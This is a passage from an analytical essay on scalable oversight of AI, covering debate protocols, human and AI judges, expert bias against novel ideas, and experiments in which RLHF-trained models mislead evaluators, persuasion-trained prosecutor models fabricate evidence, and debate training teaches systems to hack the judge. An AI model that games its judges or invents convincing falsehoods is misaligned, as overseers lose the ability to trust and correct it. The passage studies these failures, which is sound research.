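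An argument is easier to check if its conclusion holds despite a few mistakes. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, a judge who examines 22 random steps has about a 90 percent chance of finding a mistake when it fails. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments like this, or for ones short enough for the systems to search completely. They think many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

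### Two attempts at a repair

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) addresses the assumption of unlimited computing power. If a system needs T steps to solve a problem, the paper's protocols let it win by arguing honestly in a number of steps proportional to T log T, even if its dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however large T is. The protocols also allow for human judgments that vary by chance.

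Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. No developer could pay experts to read every contract that a system drafts in training. In a doubly-efficient debate, one system commits to a written argument that the contract is correct. The other predicts how a person would judge each step of the argument and points to one that a person would reject. People then examine only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a form of process-based feedback because it tests whether people would endorse the reasoning behind a result.

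This would expose the mistake in the 1,000-step argument if a person could judge every step and the opponent could predict those judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly require that the system be able to write out its reasoning so that careful people could, with enough time, check all of it.

Systems can't always do this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short in the form an AI system uses and impossibly long in a form people can judge. For example, if the length of the human version were the cube of the length of the system's version, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. A debate would then have to explore the long version without writing it out, and obfuscated arguments would become possible again.

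Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, is meant for this situation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it in a safety case sketch, an outline of the argument a developer would need to make to show that a system is safe. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. In earlier protocols, a flawed argument won if the opposing system couldn't find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate is designed to prevent this.

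Probabilities help because they can cast doubt on the conclusion even when the estimator can't locate the mistake. In a simplified case, the estimator gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 percent chance of being correct. If the chances are independent, the probability that all the steps are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

The same calculation also weakens confidence in the correct argument. Every step there deserves 100 percent, but estimating each at 99.9 percent reduces confidence in the conclusion from 100 to 37 percent. UK AISI's sketch excludes such cases by assuming stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer. A conclusion that needs only 900 of 1,000 observations to be accurate would be stable, since it remains almost certain when each has a 99.9 percent chance of being accurate.

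When a question is unstable, prover-estimator debate gives no answer. UK AISI considers this safe, but a correct action that depends on a long, fragile argument still wouldn't get approval. The sketch gives no evidence that the important questions are stable, and leaves open whether researchers can turn unstable arguments into stable ones. One commenter on the protocol admired the formal result but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are for methods that break questions into parts.

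### What the safety case asks of human judges

UK AISI's sketch is about a system that helps an AI company with research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It compares debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible line of argument and has people judge the end of each one. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers by exploring only one line. Even if it does, the answers will be right only if the people who judge the end points are reliable enough.

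The human judges don't have to be right every time. UK AISI expects random errors to even out during training, but consistent errors would teach the system to give wrong answers. Developers would therefore have to show that the judges' consistent errors stay within some limit. For cost reasons, an AI model would make most of the judgments, so developers would also have to show that the model imitates the human judges accurately.

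Trial debates could provide some of this evidence. In mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' decisions with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse in fields without such answers. There, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. UK AISI doesn't know how low the rate of consistent error would have to be. It expects good human judgment to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to secure, and suggests giving judges better tools, choosing them carefully, and letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge.

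Some truths may be recognisable only by someone who has seen many examples, and debate couldn't establish those. Some false claims may also have convincing arguments, for instance because a word changes its meaning partway through. Cross-examination catches such changes in meaning, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

The plan also requires several debates to all find in favour of a research paper the system has written before anyone uses it. Suppose each debate wrongly rejects a sound paper 10 percent of the time and wrongly approves a bad one 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, five debates would let through only 1 bad paper in 100,000, but would also reject 41 percent of the sound ones. If the judges share a prejudice against unfamiliar methods, the errors aren't independent, and the same sound papers will fail repeatedly. Shared blind spots would also let through the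 same bad papers.

UK AISI limits the sketch to settings where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. It also assumes that the debaters don't hold back good arguments during training, and says nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. UK AISI doesn't think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind with 2025 techniques.

### Experiments with AI judges

In 2024, two groups tested debate with language models. Khan and colleagues had debaters argue for different answers to a question, using short quotations from a long article that the judge couldn't see. Judges chose the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also tested judges that were weaker models than the debaters, and found that debate could improve the judges' accuracy.

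Both groups compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from one adviser who has a 50 percent chance of defending the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this a weak comparison because it mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one. They also object to using the judge's accuracy as the measure, because a judge who provides no oversight can still score well. On a sample of school mathematics problems, a judge who believed whatever a language model chose to argue would have been right more than 90 percent of the time, because the model usually chose the correct answer.

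Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much a system gains by defending the truth. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer when the system argues for it, and p₂ the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer when the system argues for that. The "agent score difference" is

log p₁ − log p₂

If the judge believes honest arguments with probability 0.8 and dishonest ones with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. A system gains by telling the truth when this difference is positive and by lying when it is negative. The experiment used a related score that avoids infinite values.

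Debate did better than every other method tested, including one in which the judge heard a single argument and couldn't ask questions. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone, perhaps because a conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead. Honesty again had a larger advantage when debaters were more persuasive, but longer debates made no significant difference. The test used only 100 grade-school mathematics problems and one judge model, GPT-4o mini. Problems this simple may not need long debates, and they don't test whether a judge would accept a correct answer that looked wrong.

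Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the results depend on the gap in ability between overseer and system. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about 1 game in 11. More capable models were better judges, but they were no better at misleading the judge when they debated. This held on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common human misconceptions, and on two other question sets. On a fourth, ability made little difference in either role.

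They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated the following chances of success:

| Test | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the hidden enemy | 13.5% |
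| Finding a hidden fault in computer code | 10.0% |
| Preventing a simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is barely better than guessing, because, as Engels and colleagues note, a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The other three tests have much lower figures, but random play almost never succeeds in them. The researchers extrapolated these figures from curves fitted to games between existing models. They instructed the models to play each role and did not train a real chain of overseers.

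The title of a July 2026 research update on reinforcement learning with debate games reports that training made proposals more accurate and that the systems learned to hack the judge. If both happen together, developers can't take a rising win rate as proof that the debaters are becoming more honest.

### Deception chess

An experiment with human advisers comes closer to the problem of a good move that looks bad. *Deception chess*, by LordWilmgaddark, describes a game in which an inexperienced player, advised by three stronger players, faces a chess program. Two of the advisers are trying to make the player lose, and the player doesn't know which two. The organiser managed to arrange only two games.

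In the first, the player had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers were several hundred points stronger. The dishonest advisers began with mostly good suggestions to earn trust. At move 17, one of them proposed a serious mistake, and the player made it after little objection. Four moves later, the honest adviser recommended a queen move that was an error, and a dishonest adviser correctly argued against it.

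At move 30, the honest adviser suggested sacrificing a pawn to reach a simple endgame the adviser thought was winning. Everyone else found this suspicious, and the player chose another move. The player still won the game, but near the end estimated a 70 percent chance that one of the two liars was the honest adviser.

The honest adviser later wondered whether it would have been better to avoid suggesting moves that looked suspicious, even when they were right. Training an AI system on a judge's decisions could teach it the same caution.

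## The argument that oversight discards superhuman solutions

If AI systems learn to hold back good ideas that look suspicious, overseers will lose some of the best work those systems could have done. Christiano, Byrnes, and Farquhar and colleagues have each described part of this problem. Together, their concerns make an argument with four premises:

1. Overseers can't recognise some of the best actions as good, even with help.
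2. Training on overseers' judgment favours only actions that they recognise as good.
3. Systems trained this way therefore don't learn the unrecognised actions.
4. The loss is large enough to matter, partly because rival developers can train on outcomes instead.

Move 37 is weak evidence for the first premise, because top professionals seem to have understood its purpose within minutes. Better evidence comes from people whose job is to judge new ideas.

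### How experts rate new ideas

Much like overseers who give approval, grant reviewers rate research before anyone has done it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease to 142 researchers, who each scored 15 of them for likely impact from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's names. A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that no earlier paper in PubMed had combined.

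After adjusting for topic, the applicant's publications and the proposal's format, the estimated score of the most novel proposal was 2.67 points lower than that of the least novel one. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. An AI system trained on ratings like these would learn to propose slightly novel ideas and avoid very novel ones.

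The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, all for proposals from within the university, and it depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the gap shrinks to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. If they are, the low scores are right on average, though some good proposals will still get low scores.

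Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose research was furthest away, perhaps because they noticed more flaws. Choosing reviewers with more relevant expertise therefore didn't make the scores more generous, and a larger panel doesn't correct a bias that its members share.

Those proposals all came from people. An example from physics is closer to the superhuman case. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space by sending laser beams down two four-kilometre arms and comparing them. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program named Urania that searches for better detectors. It adjusts the lasers, mirrors and distances in a general template with up to several hundred settings, and keeps the designs that are most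 sensitive in simulation. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager's settings for the same signals.

Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO in the mid-2000s, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that he would have called one such design ridiculous if his students had brought it to him. His team needed months to understand it. The program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. This probably reduces noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

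Mario Krenn had a similar experience with a program that designs experiments on entanglement, a quantum link between particles. The program proposed a new way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, and Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong". His team then showed mathematically that the design should work, and in December 2024 a group in China built it and confirmed that it worked.

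If Adhikari's first impression had determined Urania's reward, the program would have learned to avoid the ring. But he came to understand the ring after several months, so the design was demonstrable. Some of the other designs may be harder to understand. Nanowerk (2025) reports that many of Urania's techniques are still completely alien to the researchers. These techniques may be beyond their understanding, or it may be that nobody has spent months studying them yet.

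How a program presents its answer also affects how quickly people can understand it. According to Live Science's *AI designs quantum physics experiments beyond what any human has conceived*, Krenn's group needed days or weeks to understand the output of an early program, MELVIN, but can read the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately.

### Teaching overseers to see the point

If people can learn to recognise superhuman actions, false rejections should become less common over time. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this with AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that accompany particular plans. They kept those that contained something absent from human games and that a second AI system could learn from examples. Then they picked positions to illustrate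 each idea.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, first tried to find the best move in a set of these positions. Next they saw AlphaZero's choices for the same positions, with the lines of play behind them. Finally they tried new positions based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
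| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The tests were small. The percentages fit 12 positions per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the fourth player's gain was a single position. The second set may also have been easier, and Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that practised without using AlphaZero. The experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it can't show how many they are unable to learn, because the ideas were selected for being teachable.

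The players' comments better show how an overseer might react. In one position, AlphaZero's line pushed a pawn that was sheltering its own king. The grandmaster had chosen another plan. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster could explain what the push achieved but still called it "not natural". In another position, AlphaZero's move put gaining space ahead of winning back a pawn. A grandmaster who had already seen examples of this idea still rejected the move, because the opponent seemed able to protect the extra pawn with a rook move. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there.

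Sometimes the players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. An approval-directed system trained by such a player would also choose the player's move.

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move. They counted a move as novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records.

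The table shows average move quality in percentage points of winning chance, relative to familiar moves played before superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017.

| | Before superhuman programs | After superhuman programs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before 2016, a teacher who marked down novel moves would have been right on average. Afterwards, novel moves were almost as good as familiar ones, so the teacher would have had very little reason to mark them down. Professionals' suspicion of novel moves had suited the ones people could invent. Boudreau's reviewers may likewise have had a habit that works for human proposals but would fail for those of a stronger system.

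The players don't seem to have simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60 percent of moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), another study of Go after AlphaGo, concludes that watching an AI system's reasoning seems to improve people's decisions. One weakness in Shin and colleagues' method is that KataGo is similar to the programs players had been studying. If these programs all overrate the same moves, players who copied those moves would appear to have improved.

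These results make it doubtful that chess and Go have many good moves that strong players can't understand with enough help. But Go professionals had years to study with programs that answered every objection immediately, and Adhikari's team had months and a simulator. An overseer who rates actions during training may have a few minutes. The first premise is much easier to defend if "even with help" means the help that developers can practically provide for each rating.

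### Learning past the overseer's mistakes

A system might also learn the right lesson from overseers who are often wrong, as a good student can learn a subject from a textbook with errors in it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting small language models supervise much larger ones:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then collected its answers to new questions, including its mistakes.
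2. They trained a large model on the small model's answers.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the student had recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor gets 60 percent right, the student 70 percent and the copy trained on correct answers 80 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap.

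On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40 percent when the two models were closer in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 percent. This third task is the most relevant to approval, because developers use such predictions as the reward when they train chatbots.

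Burns and colleagues think student models do better than their supervisors because they learned much of what they need from their earlier training on text, and the supervisor's answers only have to bring it out. Students tend not to learn scattered mistakes, which don't match anything they learned before, but consistent mistakes are easier to learn. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the errors, although larger students copied fewer.

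Because a bias against unfamiliar actions is consistent, a capable model could easily learn it as a simple rule, "give a low rating to whatever looks odd." Weak-to-strong generalization may therefore be least effective at correcting this bias, which is the most important source of error here.

The researchers improved the results on language tasks by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80. Applied to unfamiliar actions, this method would let a system overrule its overseers whenever it was confident. That would prevent some false rejections, but the overseers couldn't tell whether the system was confident because it was right.

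Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results could be too optimistic. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting how people judge things, which would make human errors easier to imitate. The student models' pretraining text also contained plenty of human-level work on similar tasks, whereas a superhuman system may have to rely on knowledge that nobody has written down.

The experiments also left out reinforcement learning. In the usual method, a student can ignore a supervisor's mistakes with little penalty, because training stops before it has learned to copy every answer. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simply fitting the supervisor's answers should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing a system towards whatever the overseer rates highest, even if the system has identified a better plan.

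Two experiments described earlier, the 2026 training on debate games and Heath's test of MONA, used reinforcement learning to train systems on imperfect judgments. Neither measured whether a system kept a good idea that its judge had underrated.

### Finding an idea without approval for each step

Even if training never rewards an action, a system may still come to use it. This could happen if the search for ideas is separated from the decision to act on them, as it was with Urania's designs. The program searched in simulation without anyone approving its individual changes, and it removed parts that made no difference to the sensitivity. Researchers then examined the best designs. Other overseers could likewise let a system explore freely where its actions have no real effects, and judge only the finished proposal.

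This requires a simulator that the search can't exploit. Krenn and colleagues calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 points across the target range of frequencies, because fewer points often produced what they call pathological solutions. They also had to penalise designs that put unreasonable amounts of light through the mirrors. Physicists understand lasers and mirrors well enough to write such rules, but nobody has a comparable simulator for a business strategy or a programme of medical research.

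A system could also approach an unfamiliar idea gradually. Boudreau's reviewers gave slightly novel proposals higher scores, so a series of small novelties might win approval when one large leap would not, and each success would make the overseers more familiar with the next idea. This works if every small step looks like progress, but the best designs in Urania's search barely improved for long periods, then improved suddenly when the program found a new strategy. Overseers rating progress might have stopped rewarding the search during a flat period.

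Human research has another safeguard that a trained system lacks. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier work which found that applicants abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. The rest continue in some form, often because a scientist can apply to another funder. A system usually trains on one developer's ratings, so a consistent bias in those ratings affects every attempt. Developers could reproduce this safeguard by training several systems with different overseers, or by showing some of the proposals that one group rated low to another group.

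For these reasons, the third premise holds only in a weaker form. A system trained on approval is less likely to find an action that its overseers underrate, and less likely to propose such an action if it finds one. The size of both effects depends on how the developers organise the search.

### Missed improvements and missed breakthroughs

Lindner told Filan that he doesn't expect MONA to match the best system that training on outcomes could produce with a well-specified reward and some luck. He thinks MONA could still produce systems good enough to automate research on AI alignment, for example. He often recognises a student's research proposal as a great idea he would never have had himself, and he expects overseers can do the same with an AI system's proposals.

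Whether that is good enough depends on whether the overseers miss improvements to things people can already do or breakthroughs that would have let people do something new.

Krenn's entanglement design is an improvement because it is a simpler way to do something physicists had known how to do since 1993. Improvements can still add up. After 2016, professional Go players gained about 0.6 percentage points in their chance of winning per familiar move. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add, gaining that much on each would raise the player's chance of winning by about 18 percentage points by the end of the opening.

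The detector designs include some of both. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive all along if its builders had had the program's ideas. A detector that can detect events 10 to 15 percent further away in every direction covers about 33 to 52 percent more space, since volume grows with the cube of distance, so LIGO could have detected up to about 50 percent more events.

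Krenn and colleagues report much larger gains for particular signals. Their best design for supernovae is on average 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, which would mean 3.8 times as many detections. For the aftermath of neutron star collisions, the average improvement is a factor of 4.1, which could mean 68.7 times as many detections. Astronomers have not yet explored that aftermath, so a detector that made it visible would be a breakthrough. Nobody has built any of these detectors, and the figures come from simulations that leave out some sources of noise.

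Ordinary measures of an overseer's accuracy barely reflect missed breakthroughs. Suppose a system makes 1,000 unfamiliar proposals, of which 900 are worthless, 99 are worth 1 point each and one is worth 1,000 points. An overseer who misjudges only the last proposal is right 99.9 percent of the time but loses 91 percent of the value. Another who accepts the breakthrough but wrongly rejects all 99 small improvements loses only 9 percent of the value, despite being right just 90.1 percent of the time. If the penalty that Boudreau and colleagues found is real, reviewers are more like the first overseer, because they favor slightly novel proposals and mark down the most novel ones.

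The existing evidence therefore supports the claim that oversight loses improvements more strongly than the claim that it loses breakthroughs. The Go and LIGO figures measure what people had overlooked when they worked alone, not what they would have rejected if a system had proposed it. Filan's suggested experiment, in which a weak Go program trains a stronger one by approval, would measure such rejections directly, at least for a game, but it would provide little evidence about breakthroughs in science.

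### Rivals who train on outcomes

A developer with no competitors could accept a weaker system and wait until overseers understood more, but Christiano pointed out that others may not wait. If a rival trains its system on results, the system can learn actions that no overseer would have approved, and the more careful developer may lose customers, investment and influence over how people use the technology.

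The strength of this pressure depends on the kind of work. Where results can be checked quickly and reliably, as in Go, the careful developer can train on them too and gives up little. Where nobody can measure results within a useful time, as with a plan for the next thirty years, the rival has nothing better to train on than the careful developer does. The pressure is greatest in between, where there is a rough measure such as profit, user ratings or the number of tests passed. The rival can train on that measure, while the careful developer may avoid it because training on it can lead to reward hacking.

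In this middle group, some of the rival's lead will be false, like the extra reward that ordinary reinforcement learning earned in the MONA experiments. But a buyer comparing two products may see only the higher score. The careful developer can then lose business to a worse system, at least until its faults become known.

Real advantages can compound if each generation of systems helps to build the next. Suppose a careful developer's systems improve by 8 percent per generation because its overseers reject some good ideas, while a rival's improve by 10 percent. After ten generations, the rival's systems are 2.59 times as capable as at the start and the careful developer's are 2.16 times, which gives the rival a lead of about 20 percent. If the rival finds a breakthrough that the careful developer's overseers rejected, the lead could be much larger and come all at once.

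The lead may not last, because successful ideas spread. Professional Go had improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then improved sharply once players could study its games and use similar programs. Similarly, a careful developer's overseers could see a rival's strange method succeed and learn to approve it. The developer would lose only the time it took to catch up, which might be a few weeks for a move in a public game of Go but could be years for a method that a rival keeps secret.

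## The argument that persuasive novelty can hide harm

Overseers could recover some of these losses by approving more of the strange proposals that come with a convincing explanation. The opposing argument is that they would also approve more harmful actions if they couldn't tell a sound explanation from a convincing false one. A system rewarded for approval will learn whatever raises approval, including ways of persuading that have nothing to do with the truth.

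Some unfamiliar actions are bad, such as AlphaGo's reply to Lee Sedol's move 78. The important questions are how much damage such actions do and how often overseers catch them.

### How much harm an overseer can let through

In this invented example, a system makes 100 unfamiliar proposals. Of these, 80 are good and add 1 point each, and 20 are harmful and subtract 10 points each.

| What the overseer does | Good proposals accepted | Harmful proposals accepted | Total |
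|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 20 | 80 − 200 = −120 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judges each proposal | 72 | 6 | 72 − 60 = +12 |
| Judges each proposal after the system has trained for persuasion | 72 | 12 | 72 − 120 = −48 |

In the third row, the overseer accepts 90 percent of the good proposals and 30 percent of the harmful ones, for a small net gain. In the last row, the system has become more persuasive, and the overseer accepts 60 percent of the harmful proposals and would do better to reject every proposal.

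Let h be the share of harmful proposals that the overseer accepts. The total is 72 − 200h, so the break-even point is h = 72/200, or 36 percent. Accepting seven harmful proposals still leaves a gain of 2 points, but accepting eight produces a loss of 8.

If the overseer accepts a share g of the good proposals and a share h of the harmful ones, the total is 80g − 200h. Raising g by one percentage point adds 0.8 to the total, while raising h by one percentage point subtracts 2. An explanation that raises both rates by 10 percentage points therefore takes the total from +12 to 0. Explanations are worth hearing only if they raise acceptance of good proposals at least two and a half times as much as acceptance of harmful ones.

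These calculations assume that people can repair the damage and carry on. If each harmful action lost 1,000 points instead of 10, the break-even rate would fall from 36 percent to 0.36 percent. Averages are a poor guide when a harm could end the enterprise, because no later gain can make up for it. Suppose each accepted harmful proposal has a 1 percent chance of causing such a harm. An overseer who accepts 6 harmful proposals in every batch of 100 has about a 55 percent chance of getting through ten batches without one, and an overseer who accepts 12 has about a 30 percent chance. An overseer facing this risk has good reason to turn down proposals that would be worth accepting on average.

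### What training on approval teaches

The acceptance rate for harmful proposals can rise even if a system never gets better at arguing. In the example, the overseer at first catches 14 of the 20 harmful proposals, and training makes proposals like those 14 rarer. If they disappear and nothing replaces them, the overseer accepts all 6 that remain, so the acceptance rate for harmful proposals rises to 100 percent while the total stays at +12. The total falls if the system replaces the proposals that the overseer caught with harmful ones that the overseer misses. Six such replacements lower it to −48.

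The best-known experiment on whether this happens is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a model using an automatic substitute for people's ratings, usually another model trained to predict them. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

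| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

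Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. If approval rose in the invented example as it did for programs, a gain of about 13 points would become a loss of about 24.

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the evaluators hadn't become careless. But the trained model's programs were tangled and hard to read, so the students had to rely on their tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. On the story questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

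Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, give strong reasons to doubt the results for the story questions. They found that the training software cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model never saw the stories at all. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 percent of its answers.

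They then repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave full stories to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from the full stories, and the original decline depended partly on the older setup.

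Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They found that the software had also cut short about 30 percent of the programming problems, and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. They accept that, in general, training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on their users' reactions.

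*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The critics answer that the original paper never mentions this.

The corrected experiment suggests that when the judge can compare an answer with the story, a model gets more reward by being right than by sounding right. An overseer facing an unfamiliar action is more like the reward model that never saw the story. But the original language model had no way to work out the right answer in most cases, so it could do little except try to sound right. A system more capable than its overseers will often be able to work out the right answer, and will gain by misleading them only where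 a false answer is more convincing than the true one. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about well-run chatbot training, but they are a good reason to worry about judges who can't check anything.

A more recent experiment avoids the problem of missing information. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence. A second model played the juror, and the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's estimated chance of convicting rose over three exchanges.

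With a sceptical juror who started at 10 percent, training the smaller of the two main models increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points. Claims with no basis in the evidence went from about 1 per game to more than 6. The models also fabricated more when tested on selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do.

Scepticism didn't protect the juror. The smaller model fabricated something in 73 percent of games after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against a sceptical one. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so the prosecutors had other ways to succeed, but the reward didn't distinguish these methods from fabrication. Language models played the juror and counted the fabrications, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have reacted.

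*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in conversations with people about politics. Training methods that made models more persuasive also consistently made them less accurate.

### Deceptive systems and convincing ones

None of this requires a system that means to deceive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes strategic deception as requiring a model to represent a difference between what it believes and what it reports, and to act on that difference. A model can learn to invent citations without doing either if raters give higher ratings to answers with citations and don't look the citations up.

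Wei and colleagues tested whether their prosecutor models knew that the claims they had made up were false. They showed the models these claims along with the evidence and asked whether each was true. The models recognised some as false, which suggests deception, and accepted others as true. They made more mistakes when asked during the trial than when asked separately. Training also made them worse at recognising a fixed set of fabrications, even though the fabrications they produced late in training were easier to spot than the early ones.

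The difference matters because methods for detecting lies work only if the system is lying. If a system has information that its plan is dangerous, overseers might find it by questioning the system or examining its internal activity. A system that has merely learned to produce convincing arguments may have no such information, in which case it would give wrong answers without lying.

Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF model. The RLHF model may still have had internal signs of its errors that the detector missed. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out, a detector built for one kind of case may fail to transfer to another. But developers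 can't assume that a detector that works on planted deception will also work on persuasion that arose by itself.

The system's motive makes no difference to the overseer's immediate decision. In the invented example, a harmful proposal loses 10 points whether or not the system knew it was harmful. Motive matters more later, because a system that intends to deceive may look for new ways around each safeguard. A system that is only convincing has no such plan, but further training could still push it past a safeguard by rewarding whatever happens to get through.

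### Whether people notice

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters changed people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the AI systems changed them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

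In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

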